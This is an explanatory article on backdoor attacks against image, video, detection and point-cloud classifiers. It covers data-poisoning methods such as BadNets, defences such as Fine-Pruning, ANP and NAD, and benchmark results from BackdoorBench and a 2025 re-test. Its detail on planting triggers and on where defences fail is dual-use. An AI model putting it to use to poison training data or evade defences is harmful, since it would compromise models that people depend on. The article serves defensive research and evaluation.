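# Evaluating backdoor defences across image, video, detection and point-cloud models

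## Backdoors, defences and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into it, during training or by editing its weights afterwards. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Backdoors are a practical worry because most people who use a neural network did not build all of it. They collect training images from public sources, pay someone else to run the training, or start from a model a stranger uploaded, and each gives an outsider a chance to tamper with the model. A backdoor defence is any method for finding the hidden behaviour, removing it, or preventing the trigger from activating it.

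Most research on defences concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes one picture and gives a probability for every class on a fixed list. The most probable class is its label. Researchers have also attacked and defended three other kinds of model. A video classifier takes a clip, which is a sequence of frames, and gives one label for the whole clip, usually the action it shows. An object detector takes one picture and gives a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. A point-cloud classifier takes a set of points in three-dimensional space, such as those from a laser scanner, and gives one label for the object they outline.

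### A poisoned dataset

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that classifies them with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label, and added the copies to the training set. In one version, they labelled each marked digit as the next digit up, so a marked 5 was labelled 6. That corner is always dark in clean MNIST images, so none of them could contain the trigger by accident.

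The network trained this way misclassified 0.48% of clean test digits, against 0.50% for the network trained on clean data, so a user who checked it on clean validation images would have found nothing wrong. On marked digits, it gave the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues then repeated the attack on American street signs, and their detector classified over 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

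In the digit example, the trigger is the group of bright pixels. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Most experiments use one target class for all triggered inputs (an "all-to-one" attack), while the version that shifts each digit to the next one up is "all-to-all". The poisoning rate is the number of altered training examples divided by the size of the training set. The MNIST attack worked at a rate of 10%. Later experiments usually use lower rates. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a survey and re-test of published defences, that 1% and 5% were the most common rates in the literature.

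BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned examples carry false labels. Someone looking through the training set might notice a 5 labelled as a 6. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. The network still learns to treat the trigger as a sign of that class. Because only images in the target class can be poisoned, the poisoning rate can't exceed that class's share of the training data. Abad and colleagues point out that this limit is 1% in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 equal classes.

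### Attackers, and the attacks that recur as tests

A threat model states what the attacker can change and what the defender can see. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the attacker can alter only a fraction of the training examples and their labels. The attacker in BadNets is much stronger and runs the whole training for a customer, who receives only the finished weights and accepts them if they do well enough on a private validation set. Other attackers edit the weights of an existing model without doing any training. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) sensibly recommends that a paper proposing an attack assume a weak attacker, to show that even a weak one is dangerous, and that a paper proposing a defence assume a strong one.

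Researchers often test defences against four attacks. BadNets stamps a small visible patch on the image and changes the label. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image and also changes the label. SIG adds faint wave-shaped stripes to images of the target class and keeps their labels, which makes it the only clean-label attack of the four. WaNet bends the image slightly and uses the distortion as the trigger. It requires an attacker who controls the training process as well as the data.

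*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, classes the BadNets trigger as visible and local and the other three as invisible and spread over the whole image. This difference matters below because some defences search for a small trigger.

### Where a defence can act

Wu and colleagues sort defences by the point in a model's life at which they step in.

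| Stage | What the defender holds | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The suspect training set | Finds poisoned examples and throws them out |
| During training | The suspect training set and control of the training procedure | Trains in a way that keeps the network from learning the trigger |
| After training | The finished weights and, usually, a little clean data | Checks the model for a backdoor, or repairs it |
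| At inference | The running model and each input as it arrives, often with a few clean examples | Rejects triggered inputs, or recovers the right answer for them |

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed act after training, and about a third act during it. After training, the attack has already succeeded and the defender usually can't access the poisoned images, so the defence depends on its clean-data budget, the amount of trusted, unpoisoned data it may use. Typical budgets are small. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) use 500 images, which is 1% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) allow 5%.

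Abad and colleagues think even these small budgets often rest on an unrealistic assumption, that the defender has some of the original training images. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face rarely has any. They could more plausibly obtain new images of the same general kind, and Abad and colleagues would prefer defences that need only those.

### How the recurring defences work

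Fine-tuning is the simplest repair. The defender continues training the model on clean, correctly labelled data and hopes that the backdoor fades. Liu and colleagues explain that this can fail because the neurons that respond to the trigger may be inactive on clean inputs. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so training on clean data leaves those neurons unchanged. On a backdoored speech recogniser, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate only from 77% to 44%.

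Fine-Pruning targets backdoor neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan an image for local features). The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall, and fine-tunes the remaining network. On the speech recogniser, this cut the attack's success rate to 2%.

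The fine-tuning step restores lost accuracy and also helps against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Liu and colleagues built one that concentrates the normal and backdoor behaviour in the same few neurons, so that pruning cannot separate them. Because clean inputs then activate the backdoor neurons too, fine-tuning can change their weights.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) picks its neurons by a different test. Wu and Wang noticed that if one disturbs the weights of a backdoored network slightly, in whatever direction does most harm, it collapses sooner than a clean network does, and its wrong answers pile up in the target class even though no trigger is present. So the neurons most sensitive to disturbance are the suspects. ANP gives each neuron a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

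$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on the clean data, $w$ and $b$ are its weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances, each limited to $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies all the weights of a neuron by that neuron's number. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards stability under the worst disturbance, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The defender then deletes every neuron whose $m$ is below a threshold, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 images can be enough to fit the numbers.

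Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) keeps every neuron. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, the "teacher", on the clean data. The original model, the "student", then trains on the same data with an extra penalty for the distance between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map here summarises how strongly a layer responds at each location of the image, and is computed by summing the squared activations across the layer's channels. In tests by Li and colleagues, averaged over six attacks, the attacks succeeded 37% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 7% of the time after NAD. This improvement is a little surprising, because the teacher is itself only a fine-tuned model and may keep some of the backdoor.

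Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, a search for a small input change that sends many inputs to one output. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of all kinds to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the defender treats that class as the target and the patch as an approximation of the trigger. The defender can then repair the model by deleting the neurons that the patch activates or by fine-tuning it on patched images with their correct labels. The method suits BadNets well, but Wu and Wang argue that natural, invisible and input-dependent triggers make this reconstruction infeasible.

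I-BAU replaces the class-by-class search with two alternating steps. It finds the one perturbation that causes the most errors when added to the clean images, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the perturbed images right. The perturbation does not have to look like the real trigger, as long as unlearning it also weakens the trigger's effect. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model with a different optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This is meant to disturb backdoor neurons that plain fine-tuning would leave alone.

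The other two baselines examine data and leave the weights unchanged. Activation clustering needs the suspect training set and a network already trained on it, but no trusted data. For each label, the defender collects the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two clusters. In the digit example, the images labelled 6 would separate into real 6s and marked 5s, because the network uses different features to classify each group as 6.

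The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the defender needs a second test. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tend to split about evenly, whereas poison forms a small separate cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where this fails, because clean and poisoned images do not separate well. Activation clustering is also hard to place in the table of stages. Wu and colleagues discuss it as a defence before training but list it as one after training, and both are partly right.

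STRIP filters inputs at inference. The defender overlays each incoming image with several clean images, one at a time, and checks the model's prediction for each mixture. Predictions for an ordinary image vary widely because the overlays partly obscure it. If the image contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class because the trigger survives the mixing. The defender therefore rejects inputs whose predictions vary too little.

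### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers score nearly all of these methods. Take $N$ clean test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a model $f$, a function $T$ that adds the trigger, and a target class $t$. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched images that the model gets right:

$$\text{Clean accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\}}{N}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the target class, counting only images that do not belong there already:

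$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{i: y_i\neq t,\ f(T(x_i))=t\}}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target class is 0. Before any defence, the model labels 940 clean images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester sets aside the 100 images of class 0 and adds the trigger to the other 900. The model puts 891 of them in class 0, so the ASR is 99%. After a repair, the model labels 920 clean images correctly and puts 18 of the 900 triggered images in class 0. Clean accuracy is now 92% and the ASR is 2%.

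The tester has to exclude the 100 images of class 0 because the model *should* put them in class 0, with or without a trigger. If the tester left them in and the repaired model labelled 95 of them correctly, the ASR would be (18 + 95) / 1,000, or 11.3%, mostly from correct labels. With those images included, a perfect repair would score about 10% on ten equal classes and about 50% on two. Wu and Wang remove the target-class images for all-to-one attacks, but the practice is not universal. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), averages over the whole test set.

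Even with the exclusion, a defence doesn't need to reach an ASR of exactly zero. A model with no backdoor and an 8% error rate, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would put about 8 of the 900 images in class 0. An ASR of 1% is therefore not evidence that a backdoor has survived.

Object detectors output a list of boxes, so testers replace clean accuracy with a score that also accounts for the boxes' positions. Attack success rate (ASR) becomes the share of triggered inputs on which the detector misbehaves as the attacker intended.

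A defence has to be judged on both clean accuracy and ASR, because doing nothing preserves clean accuracy, and a model that always predicts the same non-target class has an ASR of zero. When Li and colleagues repaired a BadNets model, Fine-Pruning and NAD left almost the same clean accuracy (81.14% and 81.17%), but ASR was 99.73% after Fine-Pruning and 4.77% after NAD. In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-tuning with a high learning rate and ANP lowered ASR by similar amounts (94.6 and 96.4 points, averaged over six attacks), but fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 points and ANP by only 1.5. Some benchmarks combine the two metrics into one score, but most papers report them separately.

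Even together, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) describe one experiment, not the defence in general. The 99.73% ASR that Li and colleagues reported for Fine-Pruning came from CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images as clean data. Wu and Wang also ran Fine-Pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with only 1% as clean data, and got an ASR of 5.34%. The networks were different. Li and colleagues suspect that theirs had so few neurons in its last convolutional layer that normal and backdoor functions shared them, and that may well be the reason. But the two models also started from different clean accuracies, about 86% and 94%, and the two published results alone are not enough to tell which difference mattered.

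## BackdoorBench: a common protocol for image classifiers

Published results like the two for Fine-Pruning are hard to compare because each team uses its own set-up. BackdoorBench runs many attacks and defences through one procedure, so a difference between two results is more likely to come from the methods. Wu and colleagues argue that papers otherwise tend to compare a new method with a few older ones on a few models, which makes the field's progress hard to judge.

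BackdoorBench had two forerunners. TrojAI (2020) is an open-source tool for building backdoored models. TrojanZoo (2022) is closer to a benchmark, with 8 attacks and 14 defences, and Wu and colleagues credit it with detailed work on trigger size, trigger transparency and how much defences reduce accuracy. The first version of BackdoorBench, also from 2022, had 8 attacks and 9 defences, and the extended version has 20 attacks and 32 defences.

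### How the benchmark is assembled

BackdoorBench includes a method only if it is easy to implement and reproduce, and is either a classic, such as BadNets, or a recent publication at a leading machine-learning or security venue. Wu and colleagues leave out methods that have many steps and depend on someone else's algorithm or a rule of thumb, because these often have too many settings or give different results across runs with the same settings. This rule is reasonable for people who have to maintain the code, but it biases the benchmark slightly. A defence that nobody else can get to work is left out rather than recorded as a failure, so the defences in the benchmark are probably more reliable than those in the literature as a whole.

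The code has an attack module and a defence module. The attack module outputs a poisoned dataset if the attacker can only alter data, or a backdoored model and its trigger if the attacker controls training. The defence module accepts either a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, and with a model it also receives a small set of clean examples. Besides detection, safe training and repair, the defence module has functions that locate the trigger in a poisoned example and identify the neurons responsible for a backdoor.

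The project also publishes its models. Visitors to its website can choose a dataset, architecture, attack, defence and poisoning rate, then download the poisoned training and test images and the trained weights. This may be the most useful part of the project, because researchers can test a new defence on exactly the same models as earlier defences. That would have prevented the trouble with Fine-Pruning, where the two teams started from different models.

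### The grid and its missing runs

Wu and colleagues used only part of the collection in the main experiment, testing 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They ran these tests on four datasets with four architectures: two older convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN), a newer one (ConvNeXt-tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The last column below gives the accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 after ordinary training on clean data.

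| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 93.65% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 98.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 100 | 50,000 | 70.97% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small photographs | 200 | 100,000 | 57.81% |

A full grid would contain 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 attack-defence pairs. Wu and colleagues report 11,492, or 3,868 fewer, and do not explain the difference in the main text.

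Some of the missing runs may be those of three pruning defences, ANP, EP and BNP, on ConvNeXt and vision transformers. These defences use information from a network's batch-normalisation layers, which those two architectures normally lack. Leaving out these combinations would remove 1,440 pairs. Wu, Chen and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* that they left ANP out on one network in the 2022 version because it lacked batch normalisation.

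The cap on clean-label poisoning also makes some runs impossible. On CIFAR-100 it rules out poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, where a class makes up 0.5% of the data, it rules out 1% as well. The results include two clean-label attacks, SIG and LC (label-consistent), and these limits would remove 640 of their pairs. Counting the 60 pairs that fall under both explanations only once, the two explanations account for 2,020 missing pairs, a little over half of the gap. The other missing pairs may be runs that crashed or that nobody carried out, but this is speculation.

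The missing pairs could distort averages. If most of them are cases where a defence does not suit a network, averaging over the remaining pairs makes that defence look better than it is.

The 8,000 pairs in the 2022 version are not comparable with the 11,492. Wu and colleagues counted an attack with no defence as a pair, so the total is 8 attacks × (9 defences + 1) × 5 poisoning rates × 4 datasets × 5 architectures. It also seems to cover the full grid, including the runs they left out.

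### Robust accuracy and two combined scores

BackdoorBench reports clean accuracy and ASR, and adds three other metrics. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model puts in their correct class. In the notation of the ASR formula,

$$\text{Robust accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i: y_i\neq t,\ f(T(x_i))=y_i\}}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}$$

A model cannot assign a triggered image to both the target class and the correct class, so ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 1. Any remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to another wrong class.

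The defence effectiveness rate (DER) and the robust improvement rate (RIR) each combine two metrics into one number. Let $A$ be clean accuracy, $S$ the ASR and $R$ robust accuracy, with subscript 0 for the backdoored model and 1 for the same model after the defence. Then

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\,S_0-S_1)-\max(0,\,A_0-A_1)+1}{2}$$

$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,\,R_1-R_0)-\max(0,\,A_0-A_1)+1}{2}$$

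DER and RIR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Wu and colleagues defined RIR themselves and took DER from the paper that introduced FT-SAM.

Suppose a backdoored model has an ASR of 95% and a clean accuracy of 93%, and a defence lowers these to 5% and 91%. DER is then (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. If clean accuracy instead falls to 43%, with the same final ASR, DER is (0.90 − 0.50 + 1) / 2 = 0.70. A defence that leaves both figures unchanged scores 0.50.

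So a repair that lowers accuracy by 50 points still scores well above doing nothing. A repair that loses no accuracy but leaves the ASR at 55% could also score 0.70. The first classifier is nearly useless, while the second works well but the attacker can still control it more than half the time. DER is therefore only safe to interpret alongside the clean accuracy and ASR.

DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, a perfect repair scores at most 0.65, so a low DER at a low poisoning rate can mean that the backdoor was weak. A defence that raises the ASR gets the same 0.50 as one that does nothing, provided that clean accuracy does not fall, because the formula counts any increase as zero. Since clean accuracy is an average, ruining one class in 100 lowers DER by only about 0.005.

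RIR measures how much a repair improves robust accuracy, which DER ignores. If the repair that scored a DER of 0.94 raises robust accuracy from 4% to 88%, its RIR is 0.91. If it raises robust accuracy only to 30%, its RIR is 0.62, although its DER is still 0.94. In the second case, a traffic-sign classifier would more often misread a marked stop sign as some wrong sign that the attacker didn't choose.

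### Results by attack and dataset

In Wu and colleagues' overview, which uses PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences lower the ASR without a large loss of clean accuracy. Most also remove BadNets easily, so removing BadNets alone is not a very demanding test of a defence. Blended is much harder to remove. Its DER stays low on all four datasets under most defences, although the attack dates from 2017 and uses one fixed pattern for every image. Wu and colleagues do not explain why, but Neural Cleanse may struggle partly because it searches for a small trigger, while the Blended pattern covers the whole image.

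For most defences, DER is also much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test on larger datasets. That seems right, but it isn't clear what causes the drop. Tiny ImageNet has more classes and training images than the others, and in the 2022 experiments it also had a longer training schedule and a larger BadNets trigger. The defences also kept settings that had worked in their original papers, which often used small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

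The drop also varies by method. In the 2022 tests, Wu and colleagues got good results with ANP against all eight attacks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the defence that worked against all eight was anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which acts during training. A ranking of defences from one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

Recovery of the correct label also varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ASR and robust accuracy usually add up to nearly 1, so most triggered images that are no longer classified as the target class are classified correctly. The sum falls further below 1 as the number of classes increases, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues reason that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more classes.

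That is probably only part of the explanation. PreAct-ResNet18 classifies only 57.81% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly and is unlikely to do better on triggered ones, so even a perfect repair would leave a shortfall of about 42 points, compared with about 6 on CIFAR-10. The difficulty of the images could therefore account for much of the shortfall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It cannot explain why GTSRB comes after CIFAR-10, because the network is more accurate on GTSRB. The number of classes, or something correlated with it, seems to have a separate effect.

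### More poison can mean a weaker attack

Without a defence, an attack mostly gets stronger as the attacker poisons more of the training data. The same is true under activation clustering and other defences that filter the training set, since they are likely to miss more poisoned examples when there are more of them.

Fine-tuning gives a different curve, in which the ASR on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 first rises with the poisoning rate and then falls sharply. Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, which also fine-tune on clean data, give similar curves. After such a defence, poisoning 10% of the data can leave a weaker backdoor than poisoning 5%.

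Wu and colleagues explain this using the LC attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classifies 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, leaving little to correct, so fine-tuning hardly changes the weights and the backdoor survives. At 10%, the network fits clean images less well and classifies 92% of the fine-tuning images correctly. Fine-tuning then changes the weights much more, which damages the backdoor. Fine-tuning also changes the network's neuron activity on triggered images far more at 10% than at 5%, which is consistent with this explanation.

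Two other defences also find the backdoor more easily when more of the training data is poisoned. ANP deletes 328 neurons against SIG at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. ABL relies on the observation that networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn real objects. Early in training, it sets aside the 1% of examples whose loss looks most suspicious, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, and later makes the network unlearn them. Against LC, none of the 500 images was poisoned at the 5% rate, so unlearning them did nothing to the backdoor, but all 500 were poisoned at 10%. BadNets is an exception to the observation behind ABL, because the network learned it more slowly than clean images. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch is so small that random image changes during training often destroy it.

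BackdoorBench does not mention that, in these examples, a 10% poisoning rate leaves no clean training images of the target class. LC and SIG are clean-label attacks, so they poison only images of the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. The network therefore never sees that class without the trigger during training. It could easily fail on clean images of the class, and those errors alone would be enough to bring accuracy down from 99% to 92%. Fine-tuning would then supply the first clean examples of the class and teach the network another way to recognise it. If so, the sharp fall at 10% comes at least partly from the lack of clean target images, and it might not occur at a slightly lower rate.

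This can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets poisons images from all classes and its ASR after NAD also rose and then fell on some architectures. In the 2022 tests by Wu and colleagues, this happened on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large, while on DenseNet-161 the ASR kept rising.

The pattern is probably not due to chance, since Wu and colleagues repeated the 2022 runs on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and got nearly the same curves. However, the results for ABL varied widely at low poisoning rates, where it often set aside the wrong images. Neural Cleanse was also unstable, detecting the backdoor and removing most of it in some runs but missing it in others, where the ASR stayed high. The main 2022 results use a single seed, so a Neural Cleanse result among them could easily have been the opposite with another seed.

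The attacker's choice of which images to poison also affects ASR at low poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them and found clear differences at a rate of 1%, but mostly small ones at 10%.

BackdoorBench also varied the trigger at test time, whereas most experiments use the same trigger in training and testing. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the BadNets patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right corner, but not to one in either bottom corner. With Blended and SIG, stronger versions of the pattern gave a higher ASR. No defence had been applied to these networks, but if repaired networks behave the same way, a stronger version of the trigger could still work even when the ASR on the original is low.

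### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves out

The 2022 supplement by Wu and colleagues lists the benchmark's fixed conditions. Every attack uses the same target class. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and ANP all get 5% of the training set as clean data. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, five times what Wu and Wang allowed when they introduced ANP. The networks are trained without extra accuracy-boosting tricks, which leaves some weak. EfficientNet-B3, for example, reached only 64.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, and several attacks failed to plant a backdoor in it.

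Wu and colleagues also keep each method's settings the same across all tests. They use the values recommended in the original paper or, where it recommends none, search for values that roughly reproduce its published results. They chose not to tune each method for each test, partly because of the resources it would take and partly because nobody has a rule for choosing good values in practice. The second reason is strong because a real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't tune the defence by measuring the ASR.

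However, a defence may perform badly because of a poorly chosen setting. Wu and colleagues later varied one setting per defence and found that ANP's pruning threshold strongly affects both clean accuracy and ASR. NAD needs a heavy penalty on attention differences to remove the Blended backdoor, but too heavy a penalty severely damages clean accuracy. I-BAU and ABL were much less sensitive to the settings varied.

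The main grid covers only the classification of images 32 or 64 pixels wide. The 2022 supplement also has an evaluation on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, and a section on language, but neither is part of the grid. Wu and colleagues plan to extend the benchmark further into language, speech and generative models. The grid runs every attack against every defence, which leaves little room for adaptive attacks designed around one particular defence. The collection includes Adap-Blend and BELT, which were built to evade existing defences in general, but they are a weaker test than an attack built against the defence being evaluated. The paper describes runs of attacks without a defence, but no control runs of a defence on a clean model.

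Baoyuan Wu, who directs the laboratory behind the benchmark, also co-authored at least seven of the 32 defences. There is no sign that this has affected the results, and public code and fixed settings offer some protection, but the overlap is still a good reason for other groups to repeat the tests.

### The state of the code

The International Journal of Computer Vision published Wu and colleagues' extended version in August 2025. The abstract gives the same number of pairs, 11,492, as the earlier preprint, so the main experiment does not appear to have grown.

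In November 2025, the BackdoorBench code repository listed 16 attacks and 28 defences, while the paper has 20 and 32. The repository lacks three of the defences, and the paper counts two uses of STRIP as separate methods. The four missing attacks matter more, because they include Adap-Blend and BELT, the two in the collection most clearly designed to evade defences. Anyone who tests a new defence with only the listed attacks will therefore skip both.

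The maintainers had also re-shared the backdoored models after an earlier download link stopped working. On the BackdoorBench home page, they promise to continuously update the methods and the leaderboard, but the repository still had only the four datasets from 2022.

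## The 2025 re-test of published defences and what fair comparison requires

The main BackdoorBench experiment uses images 32 or 64 pixels wide, so it does not show whether a defence works on ordinary photographs. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a re-test that includes ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also surveyed 183 papers to see how researchers had tested their defences.

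### How 183 papers tested their defences

The survey covers 181 papers from nine leading security and machine learning conferences between 2018 and 2025, with the last year incomplete. Abad and colleagues also added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which were published elsewhere, because later papers often use them for comparison.

A typical paper tests its defence on three datasets, with one to three kinds of network and up to five attacks. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset. BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks, although both date from 2017.

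| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Publishes source code | about 80% |
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Considers an adaptive attack | about 58% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Reports running time | about 5% |
| Measures how well the attack hides | 9 of 183 |

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of defences are tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that 73% are tested *only* on those two. The introduction's version must be the right one, because most papers in the survey use three datasets.

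The introduction also claims that researchers almost never test adaptive attackers, which conflicts with the survey's figure of 58%. The 58% is easier to trust because it comes with a consistent breakdown, about 55% at machine-learning conferences and 67% at security conferences. It may still overstate how well researchers test against adaptive attackers, since the survey records whether a paper considered one, and even a weak attempt would count.

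Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy (about 48% at machine-learning conferences and 39% at security conferences). Some of the others propose detectors, which researchers evaluate with different measures. But when a paper proposes a repair, readers can learn very little from the ASR without the clean accuracy.

### Sixteen defences and five attacks

Abad and colleagues re-test 16 defences, as their abstract states. Their introduction gives the number as 15, but the list of selected defences has 16 names in 15 rows, because I-BAU and BAN share a row. They score 13 of the defences by clean accuracy and ASR, and use the other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, only to detect whether a model contains a backdoor. All 16 have public code that runs, so the selection leans towards reliable methods, as BackdoorBench's does.

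Four of the five attacks are dirty-label (BadNets, Blended, WaNet and AdvDoor) and one is clean-label (Narcissus). AdvDoor uses a perturbation computed to mislead the network on any image. The datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The models are three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The poisoning rates are 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

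Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 runs, not counting Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. These runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Many ImageNet-1K runs hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

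Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, often failed even against undefended networks. AdvDoor's ASR was below 6% on MNIST and below 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, and Narcissus's was below 2% on both. CIFAR-100 is the only dataset on which all five attacks implanted a working backdoor. The ImageNet-1K results therefore depend on BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which are all dirty-label attacks.

### Results by dataset

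Several of the re-tested defences are newer than the baselines in BackdoorBench. Before training, Metasift searches the suspect data for a subset free of poison. With PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. Spectral Signatures removes training images whose internal features are outliers. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes a filter that extracts the backdoor behaviour from the suspect model and uses it to recognise incoming images that contain a trigger.

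*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) divides the network into a large stem and a small head that makes the final classification. While the network trains on the poisoned data, the stem is also trained to help reconstruct each input image. This keeps the stem learning ordinary visual features, so the head should learn the backdoor instead. The defender then discards the head and trains a new one from scratch on a small clean set.

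The table gives averages over networks and attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. For comparison, undefended networks trained on clean data average about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | did not finish | did not finish |
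| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| BaDExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

Metasift was the only defence that held up on ImageNet-1K, but it would have looked ineffective if tested only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, its clean accuracy stayed at about 71% at every poisoning rate, and its ASR never exceeded 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, it left a nearly useless classifier, and its ASR rose from 8% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68% at the highest.

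Abad and colleagues give no reason for this reversal. The subset that Metasift keeps may be too small to train a good CIFAR-100 network, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, while ImageNet-1K has more than 1,000 on average. A small subset could explain the low accuracy but not the high ASR, which probably means poisoned images got into the subset.

By contrast, PDB and NAD gave the best compromise between clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-100 but failed on ImageNet-1K, where PDB did not finish within ten hours and NAD left the network unusable. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%.

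The ASR of 50% for NAD on ImageNet-1K is almost certainly an artefact, because it is also 50% in the runs with no poison, where there is no backdoor to activate. NAD's networks have a clean accuracy of 0.1%, which is no better than chance on 1,000 equal classes, and each network probably puts every image in the same class. If that class is the target, the ASR is 100%, and if not, it is 0%. An average of 50% would then mean that half of the networks put every image in the target class. The averages for Reback, another defence that acts during training, fit this explanation. They are 50%, 57.1% and 62.5%, or one half, four sevenths and five eighths, again with a clean accuracy of 0.1%.

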